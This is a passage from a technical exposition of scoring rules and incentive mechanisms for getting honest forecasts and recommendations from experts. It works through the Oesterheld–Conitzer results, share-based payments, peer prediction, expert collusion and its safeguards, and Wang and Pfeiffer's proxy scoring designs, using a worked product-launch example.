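The third condition excludes one kind of lie, which the firm could punish by fining an expert whenever something happens that he had declared impossible. An honest expert would never pay this fine, so adding it to a share would keep the rule proper. The second condition lets the proof compare an action with slightly better and slightly worse ones.

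The theorem concerns strict incentives. An expert who neither loses nor gains by misstating the risk of a launch may well tell the truth if the firm asks. But if he has to work to estimate the risk, or has some outside reason to hide it, a payment that is proper but not strictly proper gives him no reason to do the work or disclose the risk.

### Proof of the theorem

The proof is easiest to follow when there is only one possible piece of evidence. In this example, the outcome is the amount the firm obtains, which can be 0, 4 or 10 million. G(P) is the payment an expert expects if he believes the recommended action has outcome probabilities P and says so.

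The licence brings in 4 million for certain, while a gamble that brings in 10 million with probability p and nothing otherwise is worth 10p million on average. If p is below 0.4, the licence is better, so a proper rule must pay an honest expert at least as much for recommending the licence as for recommending the gamble. If p is above 0.4, the reverse holds. The rule must satisfy both conditions because the expert might face exactly this choice, and the firm wants a rule that works for all beliefs.

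G cannot jump as p changes. If it did, an expert whose belief lay just on the side of the jump where G is lower could submit a report from the other side. A tiny change in his belief barely alters the payment he expects from any given report, so this lie would pay him more than honesty, and the rule would not be proper. As p approaches 0.4, the expected payment for the gamble is never above the licence's on one side and never below it on the other, so the two payments must be equal at p = 0.4.

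The same argument applies to any action with an expected value of 4 million, so all such actions must give an honest expert the same expected payment as the gamble with p = 0.4. The Brier score violates this requirement, because its expected payment is 1 for the licence and 0.52 for the gamble.

It remains to show that an expert can misstate everything except the expected value at no cost. Suppose he recommends a launch and believes P, which gives 10 million a probability of 0.4 and 0 a probability of 0.6. He considers reporting R, which gives 10 million a probability of 0.2, 4 million a probability of 0.5 and 0 a probability of 0.3. Like P, R has an expected value of 4 million. R is an equal mixture of P and the licence, as if a fair coin toss decided which of the two the firm would get.

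Another expert who believes R and reports it has an expected payment of G(R). This is the average of two amounts: what the report R earns on average when the outcome follows P, and what it earns when the outcome is a certain 4 million. The first amount cannot exceed G(P), since no report has a higher expected payment than P for someone who believes P. For the same reason, the second cannot exceed the honest payment for the licence. P, R and the licence have the same expected value, so their honest payments are equal. The average of the two amounts therefore equals their shared upper limit, which is possible only if both amounts reach it. So the report R earns exactly G(P) on average when the outcome follows P, and the expert who believes P loses nothing by reporting R.

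Other false reports may need different mixture weights. If R gives positive probability to everything that P does, R is a mixture of P, with some small weight, and a remainder that also has the same expected value. The same argument then applies.

When there are several possible pieces of evidence, Oesterheld and Conitzer apply the same steps to the payment averaged over them. The payment for a particular piece can then differ between P and R, as long as the differences average to zero.

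### Why nobody may bet against the project

Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem also requires the firm to pay the expert the same amount for any two outcomes with the same value, apart from some extreme cases. For example, the firm can't pay him more for 4 million from a licence than for 4 million from a launch.

Their Lemma 4.1 adds that, for any given report and evidence, the payment must have the form

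slope × value obtained + constant,

with a slope that is never negative. The expert's report and the evidence can affect the slope and the constant, but the outcome cannot.

Suppose an expert reports an expected value of 6 million, and two different actions are both truly worth that much. Each has a 1/3 chance of bringing in 10 million. Otherwise, the first brings in 4 million, while the second has a 0.4 chance of bringing in 10 million and a 0.6 chance of bringing in nothing. By the argument above, the report must earn the same on average for both actions. They differ only in the second case, so the payment for 4 million must equal 0.4 times the payment for 10 million plus 0.6 times the payment for zero. On a graph of payment against the value obtained, the point for 4 million therefore lies on the straight line between the points for zero and 10 million. The same reasoning applies to any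 other amount.

This rules out some common ways of paying consultants. Suppose the firm pays Expert 1 a success fee of 1 if it obtains 10 million, and nothing otherwise. When demand is weak, he earns 0.2 on average by recommending a launch and nothing by recommending a licence, so he recommends a launch, which costs the firm 2 million on average. Suppose the firm instead pays him 1 if it obtains at least 4 million. When demand is strong, he earns 1 for certain by recommending the licence and only 0.6 on average by recommending a launch, so he recommends the licence, which again costs the firm 2 million on average.

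The slope can't be negative because the expert would then gain from a worse outcome. He could submit the same predictions and recommend the action with the lowest expected value. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the principal must not let experts short-sell shares in her project, that is, sell shares they don't own to profit if the value falls. This also holds with several experts, as long as each one's evidence could support any beliefs about the others' evidence and about the actions' outcomes.

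In a market that predicts rain, short-selling is useful because it lets a trader lower a forecast he thinks is too high, and he has no influence over the weather. An adviser, however, can influence the project through his recommendation. Suppose Expert 1 had to pay the firm 0.1 for every million it obtained. When demand is strong, he would expect to lose 0.6 on the launch and 0.4 on the licence, so he would recommend the licence even though the launch would be expected to bring the firm more.

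The firm also needs to consider bets the expert makes elsewhere. If his contract gives him a share of 0.1 but a private bet costs him 0.3 for every million the firm obtains, he loses 0.2 per million overall and wants the project to fail.

### Selling shares at a rising price

The firm can still reward Expert 1 for reporting the expected value honestly. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the firm can learn this value by selling him shares at a rising price. A free share doesn't reward honest reporting, because he receives the same amount whatever expected value he reports.

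Suppose one share pays 1 for every million the firm obtains. The price per share starts at zero and rises steadily as an expert buys more, reaching 1 after 0.01 shares, 2 after 0.02 shares and so on. An expert who thinks the recommended action is worth 6 million expects each share to pay 6, so he buys until the price reaches 6 and he owns 0.06 shares. The firm can work out his expected value from the amount he buys.

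He doesn't actually have to trade. He can report an expected value m, and the firm can calculate what he would have bought and pay him

0.01 × (my − m²/2),

where y is the value obtained in millions. The first term is the return on 0.01m shares, and the second is their total cost. If the true expected value is 6, reporting 6 earns him 0.01 × (36 − 18) = 0.18 on average. Reporting 4 earns him 0.01 × (24 − 8) = 0.16.

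| Reported expected value | Shares bought | Total cost | Expected return | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.080 | 0.24 | 0.160 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.30 | 0.175 |
| 6 (honest) | 0.06 | 0.180 | 0.36 | 0.180 |
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.245 | 0.42 | 0.175 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.320 | 0.48 | 0.160 |

If he reports too little, he misses shares that would have paid more than they cost, and if he reports too much, he buys some that cost more than he expects them to pay. In both cases, the loss is 0.005 times the square of his error.

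This payment also gives him a reason to recommend the better action. An honest expert expects 0.005 times the square of the recommended action's value, which is 0.18 for a launch worth 6 million and 0.08 for the licence. If the launch were worth only 4.1 million, he would expect about 0.084 from recommending it, which is still more than 0.08. His advantage is small because the firm's gain is small, but recommending the better action never lowers his expected payment, whereas it did when the firm combined a share with the Brier score.

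The rule has the same form as the earlier ones. It is Chen and Kash's payment multiplied by 0.005. Their payment becomes Othman and Sandholm's when success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0.

The firm can choose a different set of prices, as long as they don't depend on the recommended action. If shares were cheaper after Expert 1 recommended a licence than after he recommended a launch, he might recommend the licence to get the discount. The price must also keep rising as he buys more if the firm wants to learn exactly how much he expects. If every share cost 5, he would buy as many as the firm allowed when he expected more than 5 million and none when he expected less, so the firm would learn only whether he expected more or less than 5 million. An expert who bought nothing would have no reason to recommend well, so the firm can give him a small share for free before it offers to sell him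 more.

Expert 1 can lose money under this scheme. If he reports 6 and the launch fails, he owes the firm 0.18. The most he can owe is 0.5, which happens if he reports 10 and the firm obtains nothing. The firm can prevent these losses by adding a fixed 0.5 to every payment, which doesn't change his incentives.

The simple formula also requires that expected values never be negative. Suppose the firm's two actions were worth −2 million and −6 million on average. An honest expert would expect to be paid 0.02 for recommending the first and 0.18 for recommending the second, so he would recommend the larger loss. The formula in effect gives him a negative number of shares, which is a bet against the project. If the firm can never lose more than 10 million, it can fix this by adding 10 million to every outcome before calculating the payment. The two actions then count as 8 million and 4 million,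 and he expects 0.32 for recommending the smaller loss and 0.08 for recommending the larger one.

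## How does one payment cover both parts when several experts report?

The firm has two expected values to learn: 6 million for launching when demand is strong and 4 million for licensing when demand is weak. So far it has sold Expert 1 only one kind of share, as if there were only one value. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme, the firm sells a separate kind of share for each finding. The same payment can then include the score for the evidence prediction, and the firm can offer it to every expert it consults.

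### Shares that pay after only one finding

An Arrow–Debreu security pays a fixed sum if a particular event occurs and nothing otherwise. By analogy, an Arrow–Debreu share pays in proportion to the value the principal obtains, but only if a particular piece of evidence turns up.

Suppose a share pays 1 for every million the firm obtains, but only if demand is strong. Expert 1 gives strong demand a probability of 0.7 and expects the firm to obtain 6 million in that case, so the share is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 to him. A similar share that pays only if demand is weak is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 to him. Oesterheld and Conitzer call these two values Arrow–Debreu means. They add up to 5.4, the expected value of the whole plan.

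The firm asks Expert 1 for 4.2 and 1.2 instead of 6 and 4. It can recover the ordinary expected values by dividing by the probabilities in his evidence prediction, since 4.2/0.7 = 6 and 1.2/0.3 = 4. This fails only for evidence to which he gives probability zero. If he reported 4.2 and 1.2 but claimed that demand was strong with probability 0.9, the firm would calculate about 4.7 and 12. It therefore needs an honest evidence prediction to interpret his other numbers.

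The weighting makes the expected payment linear in the expert's beliefs. When the evidence is e and the principal obtains y, a proper rule pays k(e) + n(e)y + g. Here n(e) is the number of shares the expert holds for that evidence, k(e) is a fixed amount for it, and g is an amount he receives or owes whatever happens. All three depend on his report. If q(e) is his true probability for e and μ(e) is the true Arrow–Debreu mean, he expects

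Σ k(e)q(e) + Σ n(e)μ(e) + g.

For any given report, this sum changes in proportion to each q(e) and each μ(e). If ordinary expected values described his beliefs, the second sum would contain products of two unknowns, and the next theorem would not apply directly.

### Proper rules and convex functions

A function is convex if its graph curves upward like a bowl, so that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below it. Oesterheld and Conitzer's Theorem 5.1 says that a rule is proper exactly when some convex function F gives the expected payments as follows. If an expert believes (q, μ) and reports (r, m), he expects

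F(r, m) + Σ k(e)(q(e) − r(e)) + Σ n(e)(μ(e) − m(e)),

where k(e) and n(e) are the slopes of F at the reported point, and no n(e) is negative. (At a kink, they can be the slopes of any plane that touches F there without rising above it.)

An honest expert expects to be paid F(q, μ), the height of the bowl at his true beliefs. If he reports something else, his expected pay is the height at his true beliefs of the plane that touches the bowl from below at his false report. That plane never rises above the bowl, so he can't gain from a false prediction or a false mean. He can't gain from a bad recommendation either, because it lowers at least one μ(e), and with no negative slopes a lower μ(e) never raises his expected pay.

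The proof in the other direction starts from any proper rule. Each possible report gives a plane of expected payments over the beliefs an expert might hold. Since the rule is proper, the honest report's plane is the highest one at his true beliefs. F is the upper surface of these planes, and the upper surface of any collection of planes is convex. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already shown that the number of shares can't be negative.

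If the bowl has no flat stretches, only reporting the true probabilities and means earns the full F(q, μ), so the rule strictly rewards honest reports of both. If n(e) is positive, the rule also strictly rewards the right recommendation for evidence e. The theorem is a special case of one in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, which covers any payoff linear in what a person privately knows. Roger Myerson's 1981 result on selling to a buyer with a private valuation is another special case.

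### Separate scores and interacting scores

Oesterheld and Conitzer's Example 4 uses the simplest bowl, F = ½Σq(e)² + ½Σμ(e)². The slopes are then the reports themselves, and the payment is

r(e) + m(e)y − ½Σ[r(e′)² + m(e′)²].

The terms in r are half the Brier score. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe them as the Brier score itself, but the factor of one half doesn't affect the incentives. The terms in m are the rising-price sale of shares, now with one sale for each finding. The example assumes that the means are positive, so that nobody holds a negative number of shares.

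If the firm measures value in tens of millions, the means are 0.42 and 0.12, and an honest Expert 1 can receive three different payments:

| Demand | Action and result | Probability | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Launch succeeds | 0.42 | 0.735 |
| Strong | Launch fails | 0.28 | 0.315 |
| Weak | License | 0.30 | −0.037 |

He receives about 0.385 on average, 0.29 from the evidence prediction and 0.095 from the shares. Claiming 0.9 for strong demand costs him 0.04. If he recommends a licence whatever the demand, the mean for strong demand falls to 0.28 and he loses 0.049, even if he reports the lower mean honestly.

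Example 4 adds two scores, one for the probabilities and one for the means, so the expert does best to report each honestly, whatever they have said about the other. Theorem 5.1 also allows rules in which the payment for one report depends on the other. For example, the firm could divide each reported mean by the reported probability to get an ordinary expected value v, and then pay vy − v²/2 in addition to half the Brier score. This rule also comes from a convex function, F = ½Σq(e)² + ½Σμ(e)²/q(e).

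Suppose Expert 1 again claims 0.9 for strong demand but reports the means honestly. The firm works out the wrong expected values, and he loses about 0.10 on the shares as well as 0.04 on the prediction. He could avoid the loss on the shares by changing the means to 0.54 and 0.04, because the firm would then again calculate 6 million and 4 million. Under an interacting rule, an expert who lies about one thing can therefore gain by lying about another, although he still earns the most by reporting everything honestly.

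Interacting rules can give an expert a stronger incentive to make honest recommendations for unlikely evidence. Suppose a finding has probability 0.1, and if it occurs, launching is worth 6 million and licensing 4 million. Under Example 4, recommending the licence for that finding lowers the expert's expected payment by only 0.001, because he holds few shares for an unlikely finding and is unlikely to be paid on them. Under the interacting rule, it lowers his expected payment by 0.01.

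*Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) confirms that a score for several quantities can be a sum of separate scores and raises the question of whether it must be. According to *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017), it must be for quantiles, such as medians, under certain conditions, but it need not be for ratios of averages with the same denominator. These ratios include probabilities and Arrow–Debreu means, which are plain averages and so have a denominator of 1.

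### Consulting both experts

In Example 5, Oesterheld and Conitzer give each of several experts a proper rule of this kind. To apply this to the firm, suppose that Expert 1's technical tests are equally likely to come out good or bad, and that demand is strong with probability 0.7 after good tests and 0.3 after bad ones. After bad tests, a launch succeeds with probability 0.3 if demand is strong and 0.1 if it is weak. The firm should then launch only if the tests are good and demand is strong.

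Say that both are the case. The consultation runs as follows:

1. Expert 1 reports good tests, a probability of 0.7 for strong demand, the plan to launch if demand is strong and license otherwise, and the means 4.2 and 1.2.
2. Expert 2 reports strong demand, a probability of 0.7 for good tests, the plan to launch if the tests are good and license otherwise, and also the means 4.2 and 1.2.
3. The firm looks up "strong" in Expert 1's plan and "good" in Expert 2's plan. Both say to launch.
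4. The firm launches. With more experts it would take a majority vote, and it needs some rule for ties.
5. It pays each expert according to his own prediction and means, the evidence the other reported, and the value it obtained.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the firm pays each expert the ordinary Brier score plus a share of 0.1 per million. Each then receives 0.82 for their predictions, and another 1 if the launch succeeds.

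The firm doesn't need to know the common prior to calculate any of this. The experts use it to form their predictions and plans.

### Why honesty is an equilibrium

A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if nobody can raise their expected payment by changing only their own strategy. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a mechanism truthful if it has a Nash equilibrium in which the principal takes a best action for every combination of evidence. They state, without writing out a proof, that honest reporting is always an equilibrium in Example 5. This follows from Theorem 5.1.

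Suppose everyone except Expert 1 is honest. Their reports then match their evidence, and he can't influence those reports because everyone reports at the same time. So his true beliefs about the others' evidence are also his beliefs about the reports he will be scored against.

No combination of lies can earn an expert more than honesty. If he is honest, the firm takes the best action given all the evidence, whatever evidence the others hold. Lying can't lead to a more valuable action, and since he never holds a negative number of shares, he can't gain by causing a different one. If the firm takes the best actions, honest probabilities and means earn him the most because the rule is proper.

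*General Truthfulness Characterizations* reduces problems with several people to problems with one in the same way. It holds the others' reports fixed, or averages over them when a person doesn't know what they will be. The argument shows that honesty is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one or that an expert always loses by lying.

### Why an expert reports his own evidence

The test results Expert 1 reports don't directly affect his own score. They affect Expert 2's score and the firm's action. Of these two, Expert 1 cares only about the action, because he holds shares.

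Suppose his tests are good but he says they are bad. Expert 2's plan then tells the firm to license, whatever the demand. Expert 1's own plan still tells it to launch if demand is strong. What the lie costs him depends on how the firm settles disagreements:

- If it follows Expert 2, it always licenses. The expected value falls from 5.4 million to 4 million, and Expert 1 loses 0.14.
- If it tosses a coin, the expected value falls to 4.7 million, and he loses 0.07.
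- If it follows Expert 1, it still takes the right action, and he loses nothing.

The lie may hurt Expert 2 much more. If demand is strong, he gave good tests a probability of 0.7, so the lie lowers his evidence score from 0.82 to 0.02.

An expert therefore has a strict incentive to report his evidence honestly only if a false report could lead to a worse action. If a licence is the best decision after either of two test results, whatever the demand, he has no financial reason to say which result he obtained.

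A principal who knows the common prior can calculate an expert's prediction from his report of his own evidence. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) studies people who rate the same product. Each rater reports only what she observed. A central office calculates what her report implies about another rater's report and pays her a proper score for that implied prediction.

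In their example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Raters have a good experience with probability 0.85 if the quality is high and 0.45 if it is low. A rater who has had a bad experience still thinks the next rater will have a good one with probability 0.54, so she would lie if the office paid her for agreeing with the next rater. Under a logarithmic score, she does better by reporting the bad experience, because she expects −0.69 if she reports it and −0.75 if she claims a good one.

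Miller and colleagues prove that honesty is then a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who lies while the others are honest expects to lose. The proof requires that different observations lead to different predictions about the other rater. The firm's case meets this condition because good tests imply a 0.7 probability of strong demand and bad tests imply 0.3. If the firm calculated Expert 1's prediction from his reported tests, falsely claiming bad tests would lower his expected evidence score by 2 × 0.4² = 0.32, regardless of how the firm settled disagreements.

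### Votes that cannot change the result

Suppose the firm hires a third expert whose evidence turns out to be irrelevant to the decision. If all three experts are honest, their plans lead to the same action. If Expert 1 instead recommends a licence regardless of demand, the other two outvote him, so the firm takes the same action and pays him the same amount as if he had been honest.

Honesty is still an equilibrium, but the incentive to recommend honestly is no longer strict, even if the payment rule is strictly proper for a single expert. That property depends on the principal following the expert's recommendation. With three honest experts and a majority vote, no expert can change the decision by changing only his recommendation, though his evidence report can still matter. If Expert 1 falsely reports bad tests, the firm licenses under both of the other experts' plans, and he loses 0.14.

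Majority voting also creates bad equilibria. Suppose all three experts report their evidence honestly but always recommend a licence. When the tests are good, the firm gets 4 million instead of 5.4 million on average, so each expert loses 0.14. No expert can change this alone, because a single vote for a launch would fail.

The firm could instead pick one of the three recommendations at random. This costs nothing when everyone is honest, and it restores the strict incentive, since always recommending a licence now costs an expert 0.14/3, or about 0.05. The equilibrium in which all three always recommend a licence disappears for the same reason. But a random choice protects the firm less against a single careless expert. If Expert 1 always recommended a licence, the firm would lose about 0.47 million on average, whereas a majority vote would prevent any loss.

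Della Penna finds a similar weakening when a principal pays a large group according to a shared record of its decision. In a family of examples where the experts' information overlaps, each expert's advantage from honesty shrinks exponentially as the overlap grows. This advantage stays constant if the principal scores each expert against a label that leaves out his own report, as the evidence score does.

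### When the colleague is lying

The firm scores Expert 1's prediction against Expert 2's report. So if Expert 2 always says "strong", Expert 1 does best to predict "strong" with certainty, even though Expert 1 believes there is a 30% chance that demand is weak.

Oesterheld and Conitzer don't discuss collusion, so the calculations below are not theirs. The calculations apply the Brier score and the share of 0.1 to the firm, and assume that Expert 1's tests are good and that the firm follows Expert 1 when the experts disagree.

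Suppose the two experts agree in advance that Expert 2 will always say "strong". Expert 1's expected evidence score rises from 0.58 to 1. The firm then launches regardless of demand, so the project's expected value falls from 5.4 million to 4.8 million, and each expert loses 0.06 on his share. Together they gain 0.42 − 0.12 = 0.30.

Expert 1 gains 0.36 and Expert 2 loses 0.06, so Expert 2 needs a side payment of more than 0.06. He also has a reason to break the agreement, because when demand is weak, an honest report would get the firm to license and raise his share by 0.2 on average. The experts therefore need some way to enforce their deal.

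The experts could earn more by telling each other their evidence before they report. Each could then predict the other's evidence with certainty, so both evidence scores would rise to 1. None of their reports would be false, and the firm would still take the best action, but it would pay 0.84 more for the same advice.

The experts can also gain without a side payment or any exchange of evidence. Suppose Expert 1 always says "good", Expert 2 always says "strong", and each predicts the other's report with certainty. Expert 1 recommends a launch whenever his tests are actually good, whatever Expert 2 says, so Expert 2 can't improve the decision by telling the truth. Expert 1 can't improve it either, because he learns nothing from Expert 2's report. This is a Nash equilibrium, and both experts earn more than they would by being honest.

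| Arrangement | Evidence scores (Experts 1 and 2) | Firm's expected value (millions) | Pair's expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.58 and 0.58 | 5.4 | 2.24 |
| Expert 2 always says "strong" | 1 and 0.58 | 4.8 | 2.54 |
| Both always report the same evidence | 1 and 1 | 4.8 | 2.96 |
| Both share evidence first, then report honestly | 1 and 1 | 5.4 | 3.08 |

*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) notes that payments based on other people's reports often have dishonest equilibria that pay more than the honest one. It also proves that, for a large class of mechanisms that don't use the common prior, honesty can never pay strictly more than certain equilibria in which everyone swaps the labels. For example, Expert 2 could say "weak" when demand is strong and "strong" when it is weak. If Expert 1 reversed his prediction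 and his plan to match, both would earn exactly what they would earn by being honest. The firm would still take the right action, but it would be wrong about demand.

### Possible safeguards

Some designs try to make honesty the most attractive equilibrium. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adjusts the payments so that, in the settings it studies, every other equilibrium still exists but pays less than honesty. This helps if experts can agree on an equilibrium before they see their evidence, because they would then choose the honest one.

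*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) describes a market in which people report in sequence. It pays each person for how much their forecast improves on an earlier one, judged by a later participant's report. Everyone repeating the same uninformative forecast is still an equilibrium, but it earns them nothing because no forecast improves on an earlier one. The firm can't use this market directly as long as its experts report simultaneously.

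A firm that consults the same experts many times can look for suspicious patterns. *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (2018) checks whether all workers give the same answer to every task and, if so, sets the score in their pay to zero. In the firm's example, demand is strong half the time, so an honest Expert 2 would report strong demand in ten unrelated studies in a row only about one time in a thousand. But the experts could agree in advance on a varied list of answers, which would be harder to detect.

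Experts can also collude without anyone lying about evidence. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) considers several forecasters who predict the same event and disagree. Suppose the firm scores both Expert 1 and a third expert on Expert 2's finding, and they believe demand is strong with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5. If both report 0.6, their combined Brier score rises by 0.04 whatever Expert 2 found. Chun and Shachter prove that, when an event has two possible results, every strictly proper scoring rule allows a sure gain of this kind. Under the Brier score, the gain grows with the square of the disagreement.

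*Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) shows that a principal can rule out these sure gains while still strictly rewarding honesty. Paying each expert a separate proper score doesn't achieve this. According to *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024), experts could still collude under the 2021 payments to raise their expected pay, and the paper proposes payments that prevent this too. Both papers concern forecasts of an outside event, so they don't cover a group in which one member writes the report that another is scored against.

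For that case, the firm needs a check that the experts don't control. Suppose it randomly selects one consultation in ten and pays an outsider to repeat the market study accurately after the decision. In those cases, it scores Expert 1 against the repeated study. If Expert 2 still always says "strong", Expert 1 will predict 0.97, and the pair's gain will fall only from 0.30 to about 0.24. Without fines, the firm would have to repeat about 61% of the studies to make the deal unprofitable. It could also fine Expert 2 whenever the repeated study contradicts him. This would happen in 3% of cases, so a fine slightly above 8 would be enough, and an honest Expert 2 would never have to pay it.

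The firm could also reduce the evidence score and leave the shares alone. If it multiplied the score by less than 2/7, the experts' deal would cost them more on their shares than it earned them on the score. Below 1/7, they would also earn less if both always reported the same evidence than if both were honest. But these limits depend on how much a wrong action costs. If launching when demand is weak were worth 3.9 million instead of 2 million, the firm would have to multiply the score by less than about 0.014 to prevent the deal.

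A smaller score also helps against experts who share their evidence with each other. Repeating the study can't detect this sharing, because the experts' reports are true. Reducing the score to a tenth of its original size would cut the extra cost of sharing to the firm from 0.84 to 0.084.

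## Can predictions of evidence make the recommendation unnecessary?

The firm pays for recommendations with shares, so it has to wait for the outcome, but it can score evidence predictions as soon as the reports are in. If the firm could work out the best action from the predictions alone, it would need neither the recommendations nor the shares. Whether it can do this depends on how much an expert's prediction reveals about what he has seen, and on what the firm already knows.

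### When the principal later observes everything that matters

The easiest case is a decision whose value depends only on the action and on a state of the world that the principal will observe whatever she does. For example, Boutilier's mayor, who is choosing between the park and the banquet hall for a ceremony, will see whether it rains either way. Suppose a ceremony in the park is worth 10 to her if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, while one in the hall is worth 6 in any weather. If the probability of rain is p, the park is worth 10 × (1 − p) on average, so she should choose it when p is below 0.4.

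She doesn't need anyone to recommend a venue, because she can pay a forecaster the Brier score for his probability of rain and then choose the venue herself. Since her choice doesn't affect the weather, a forecaster with no stake in the venue has no reason to mislead her.

The mayor could also ask for a recommendation and pay for it without following it. Della Penna describes a payment, which can be called a decision-value score, that gives the expert the value his recommended action has in the state that occurs. If the forecaster recommends the park, he earns 10 when it stays dry and nothing when it rains, even if the mayor held the ceremony in the hall. If he thinks the probability of rain is 0.3, he expects 7 from recommending the park and 6 from recommending the hall. (The mayor can pay a fraction of these amounts.)

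With a share, by contrast, an expert whom his colleagues outvote loses nothing by recommending a worse action. Under the decision-value score he does.

A recommendation still contains less information than a probability. Suppose the prior probability of rain is 0.2, and two forecasters, each using only his own instrument, both arrive at 0.35. Each would recommend the park. Each forecaster's evidence has multiplied the odds of rain by about 2.15. If the instruments err independently, the mayor can apply that factor twice, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.16 and the probability of rain to 0.54. She should rent the hall, although both forecasters recommended the park.

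The firm can't use this method directly, because after licensing its product it never learns whether a launch would have worked.

### Inferring an expert's evidence from his prediction

A principal who will never observe the relevant state can score the experts against each other's evidence instead. In peer prediction, the method of Miller and colleagues, the central office works out a rater's prediction from the signal she reports. The principal can also work out an expert's signal from his prediction about his colleague, provided that each signal he might receive leads him to a different prediction.

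Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad. Two experts each receive a favourable or unfavourable signal about it, and each signal is right two times in three, independently of the other's errors. After a favourable signal, Expert 1 thinks the project is good with probability 2/3. He therefore expects his colleague's signal to be favourable with probability

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

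After an unfavourable signal, the probability is 4/9. A principal who hears 5/9 from both experts knows that both signals were favourable, so the project is good with probability 4/5. If the signals conflict, the probability is 1/2, and if both are unfavourable, it is 1/5. Suppose a good project brings in 10 million, a bad one nothing, and the alternative 4 million. The principal should then go ahead unless both signals are unfavourable, and she can work this out without a recommendation.

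The method gives experts only a weak incentive to be honest, because the two honest predictions, 5/9 and 4/9, are close together. Under the Brier score, an expert who pretends to have received the other signal loses, on average, the squared distance between the predictions, which is 2 × (1/9)² = 2/81, or about 0.025. If the principal could score him on whether the project itself was good, the honest predictions would be 2/3 and 1/3, and he would lose 2/9 by pretending, nine times as much. The loss is smaller when he predicts his colleague's signal because that signal is sometimes wrong.

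A small outside interest can therefore outweigh the score. An expert who predicts 5/9 receives about 0.60 if his colleague's signal is favourable and 0.38 if it isn't, a spread of 2/9. If the firm scales up the score until this spread is $9,000, lying still costs Expert 1 only $1,000 on average. A company that wants the project cancelled could therefore bribe him with slightly more than that to give an unfavourable report.

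The problem gets worse quickly as the signals become less accurate. If each signal is right with probability a, the two predictions differ by (2a − 1)², and pretending costs the expert 2(2a − 1)⁴.

| Probability that a signal is right | Prediction after a favourable signal | Cost of pretending | Spread in pay needed to offset an outside gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.820 | 0.8192 | 1.6 |
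| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.1250 | 4 |
| 2/3 | 0.556 | 0.0247 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 0.520 | 0.0032 | 25 |
| 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.0002 | 100 |

When raters observe the same product with independent errors, as in the model of Miller and colleagues, two different signals lead to the same prediction only by coincidence. Honesty is therefore almost always a strict equilibrium, though there are others. But the proof doesn't guarantee that lying reduces a rater's expected payment by much.

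### Scoring experts against a proxy

Wang and Pfeiffer use predictions of this kind to help their company choose between two product lines. They propose three ways to obtain the proxy, the signal that the experts predict:

- **The company's own signal.** The company reveals its signal only after the experts have reported. It can then pay them at once, because the score doesn't depend on how the chosen line performs.
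- **An adviser's signal.** A company without a signal of its own gives one expert part of its profit and asks him what he observed. The others then predict his signal. The company has to wait for the profit before it can pay him, and it must keep him out of the forecasting.
- **A signal from one of two peers.** The company pays two experts for agreeing with each other, with a penalty for agreeing blindly, which it calculates from their answers to earlier, similar questions. The remaining experts predict the signal of one of the two. No payment depends on the outcome, which is useful if success takes years to show.

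The second design gives the adviser a share again, but he reports a signal instead of recommending an action. As with the evidence reports in Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme, he has a strict incentive to be honest only if a false signal could lead to a worse choice. Wang and Pfeiffer use a single adviser because they consider it an open question how to pay several advisers who may disagree. Oesterheld and Conitzer's combination of shares and evidence reports is one answer. The second and third designs also fail if the people who supply the proxy collude with those who predict it.

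In one of Wang and Pfeiffer's examples, Expert 1 has a favourable signal about line 1 and Expert 2 has a favourable signal about line 2. The company's own signal about line 1 is unfavourable. Each line is equally likely to succeed or fail before anyone sees a signal, and each signal is right two times in three. Expert 1 should therefore raise the forecast probability that the company's signal about line 1 is favourable from 1/2 to 5/9. (The printed example gives 0.67, but that is the probability that the line succeeds.) Expert 2 does the same for line 2.

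The company converts a forecast f of its own signal into a probability of success by calculating 3f − 1, which gives 2/3 for both lines. Its own unfavourable signal then lowers the probability for line 1 to 1/2, so it chooses line 2.

Expert 1 loses money here even though he was honest and useful. The company pays him the improvement in the Brier score over the previous forecast, which is about −0.12 because the company's signal was unfavourable. He would have gained about 0.10 if it had been favourable. Before he knows the signal, he expects to gain only 1/162, or about 0.006. Expert 2 receives nothing, because the company has no signal about line 2. If the company's signal is equally likely to concern either line, the average cost of pretending falls from 2/81 to 1/81.

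Wang and Pfeiffer tested the first design in a simulation with two actions, using computer programs as the three experts and the principal. In each round, every program received a signal about one of the actions, and each signal had a two-in-three chance of being correct. The experts forecast the principal's signal one after another, and each adjusted its way of forecasting to earn a higher Brier score. The principal learned from the outcomes of its own choices how to use its signal and the final forecast to pick an action.

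The final forecasts stopped improving after about five million rounds. By then, the principal's choices succeeded about as often as choices based on a Bayesian calculation that used every signal. This suggests that self-interested learners can find the honest strategy without anyone explaining it to them, even though the rewards for honesty are small.

The simulation is weaker evidence that a real principal could do the same, because a firm can't launch millions of similar products to learn how to interpret its experts' forecasts. The principal program learned by choosing actions at random, with probabilities that shifted toward the actions that had worked. The experts' incentives didn't depend on its choices, so it could have stopped randomizing once it had learned the right mapping. Wang and Pfeiffer didn't simulate the other two designs, and they leave tests with human experts to future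 work.

More recently, Della Penna treats a proxy as one of several interchangeable ways to score an expert on something the expert's advice can't affect. Della Penna's bound on the damage from a leaky label matters even more when the incentive to be honest is as small as 2/81.

### When predictions reveal too little

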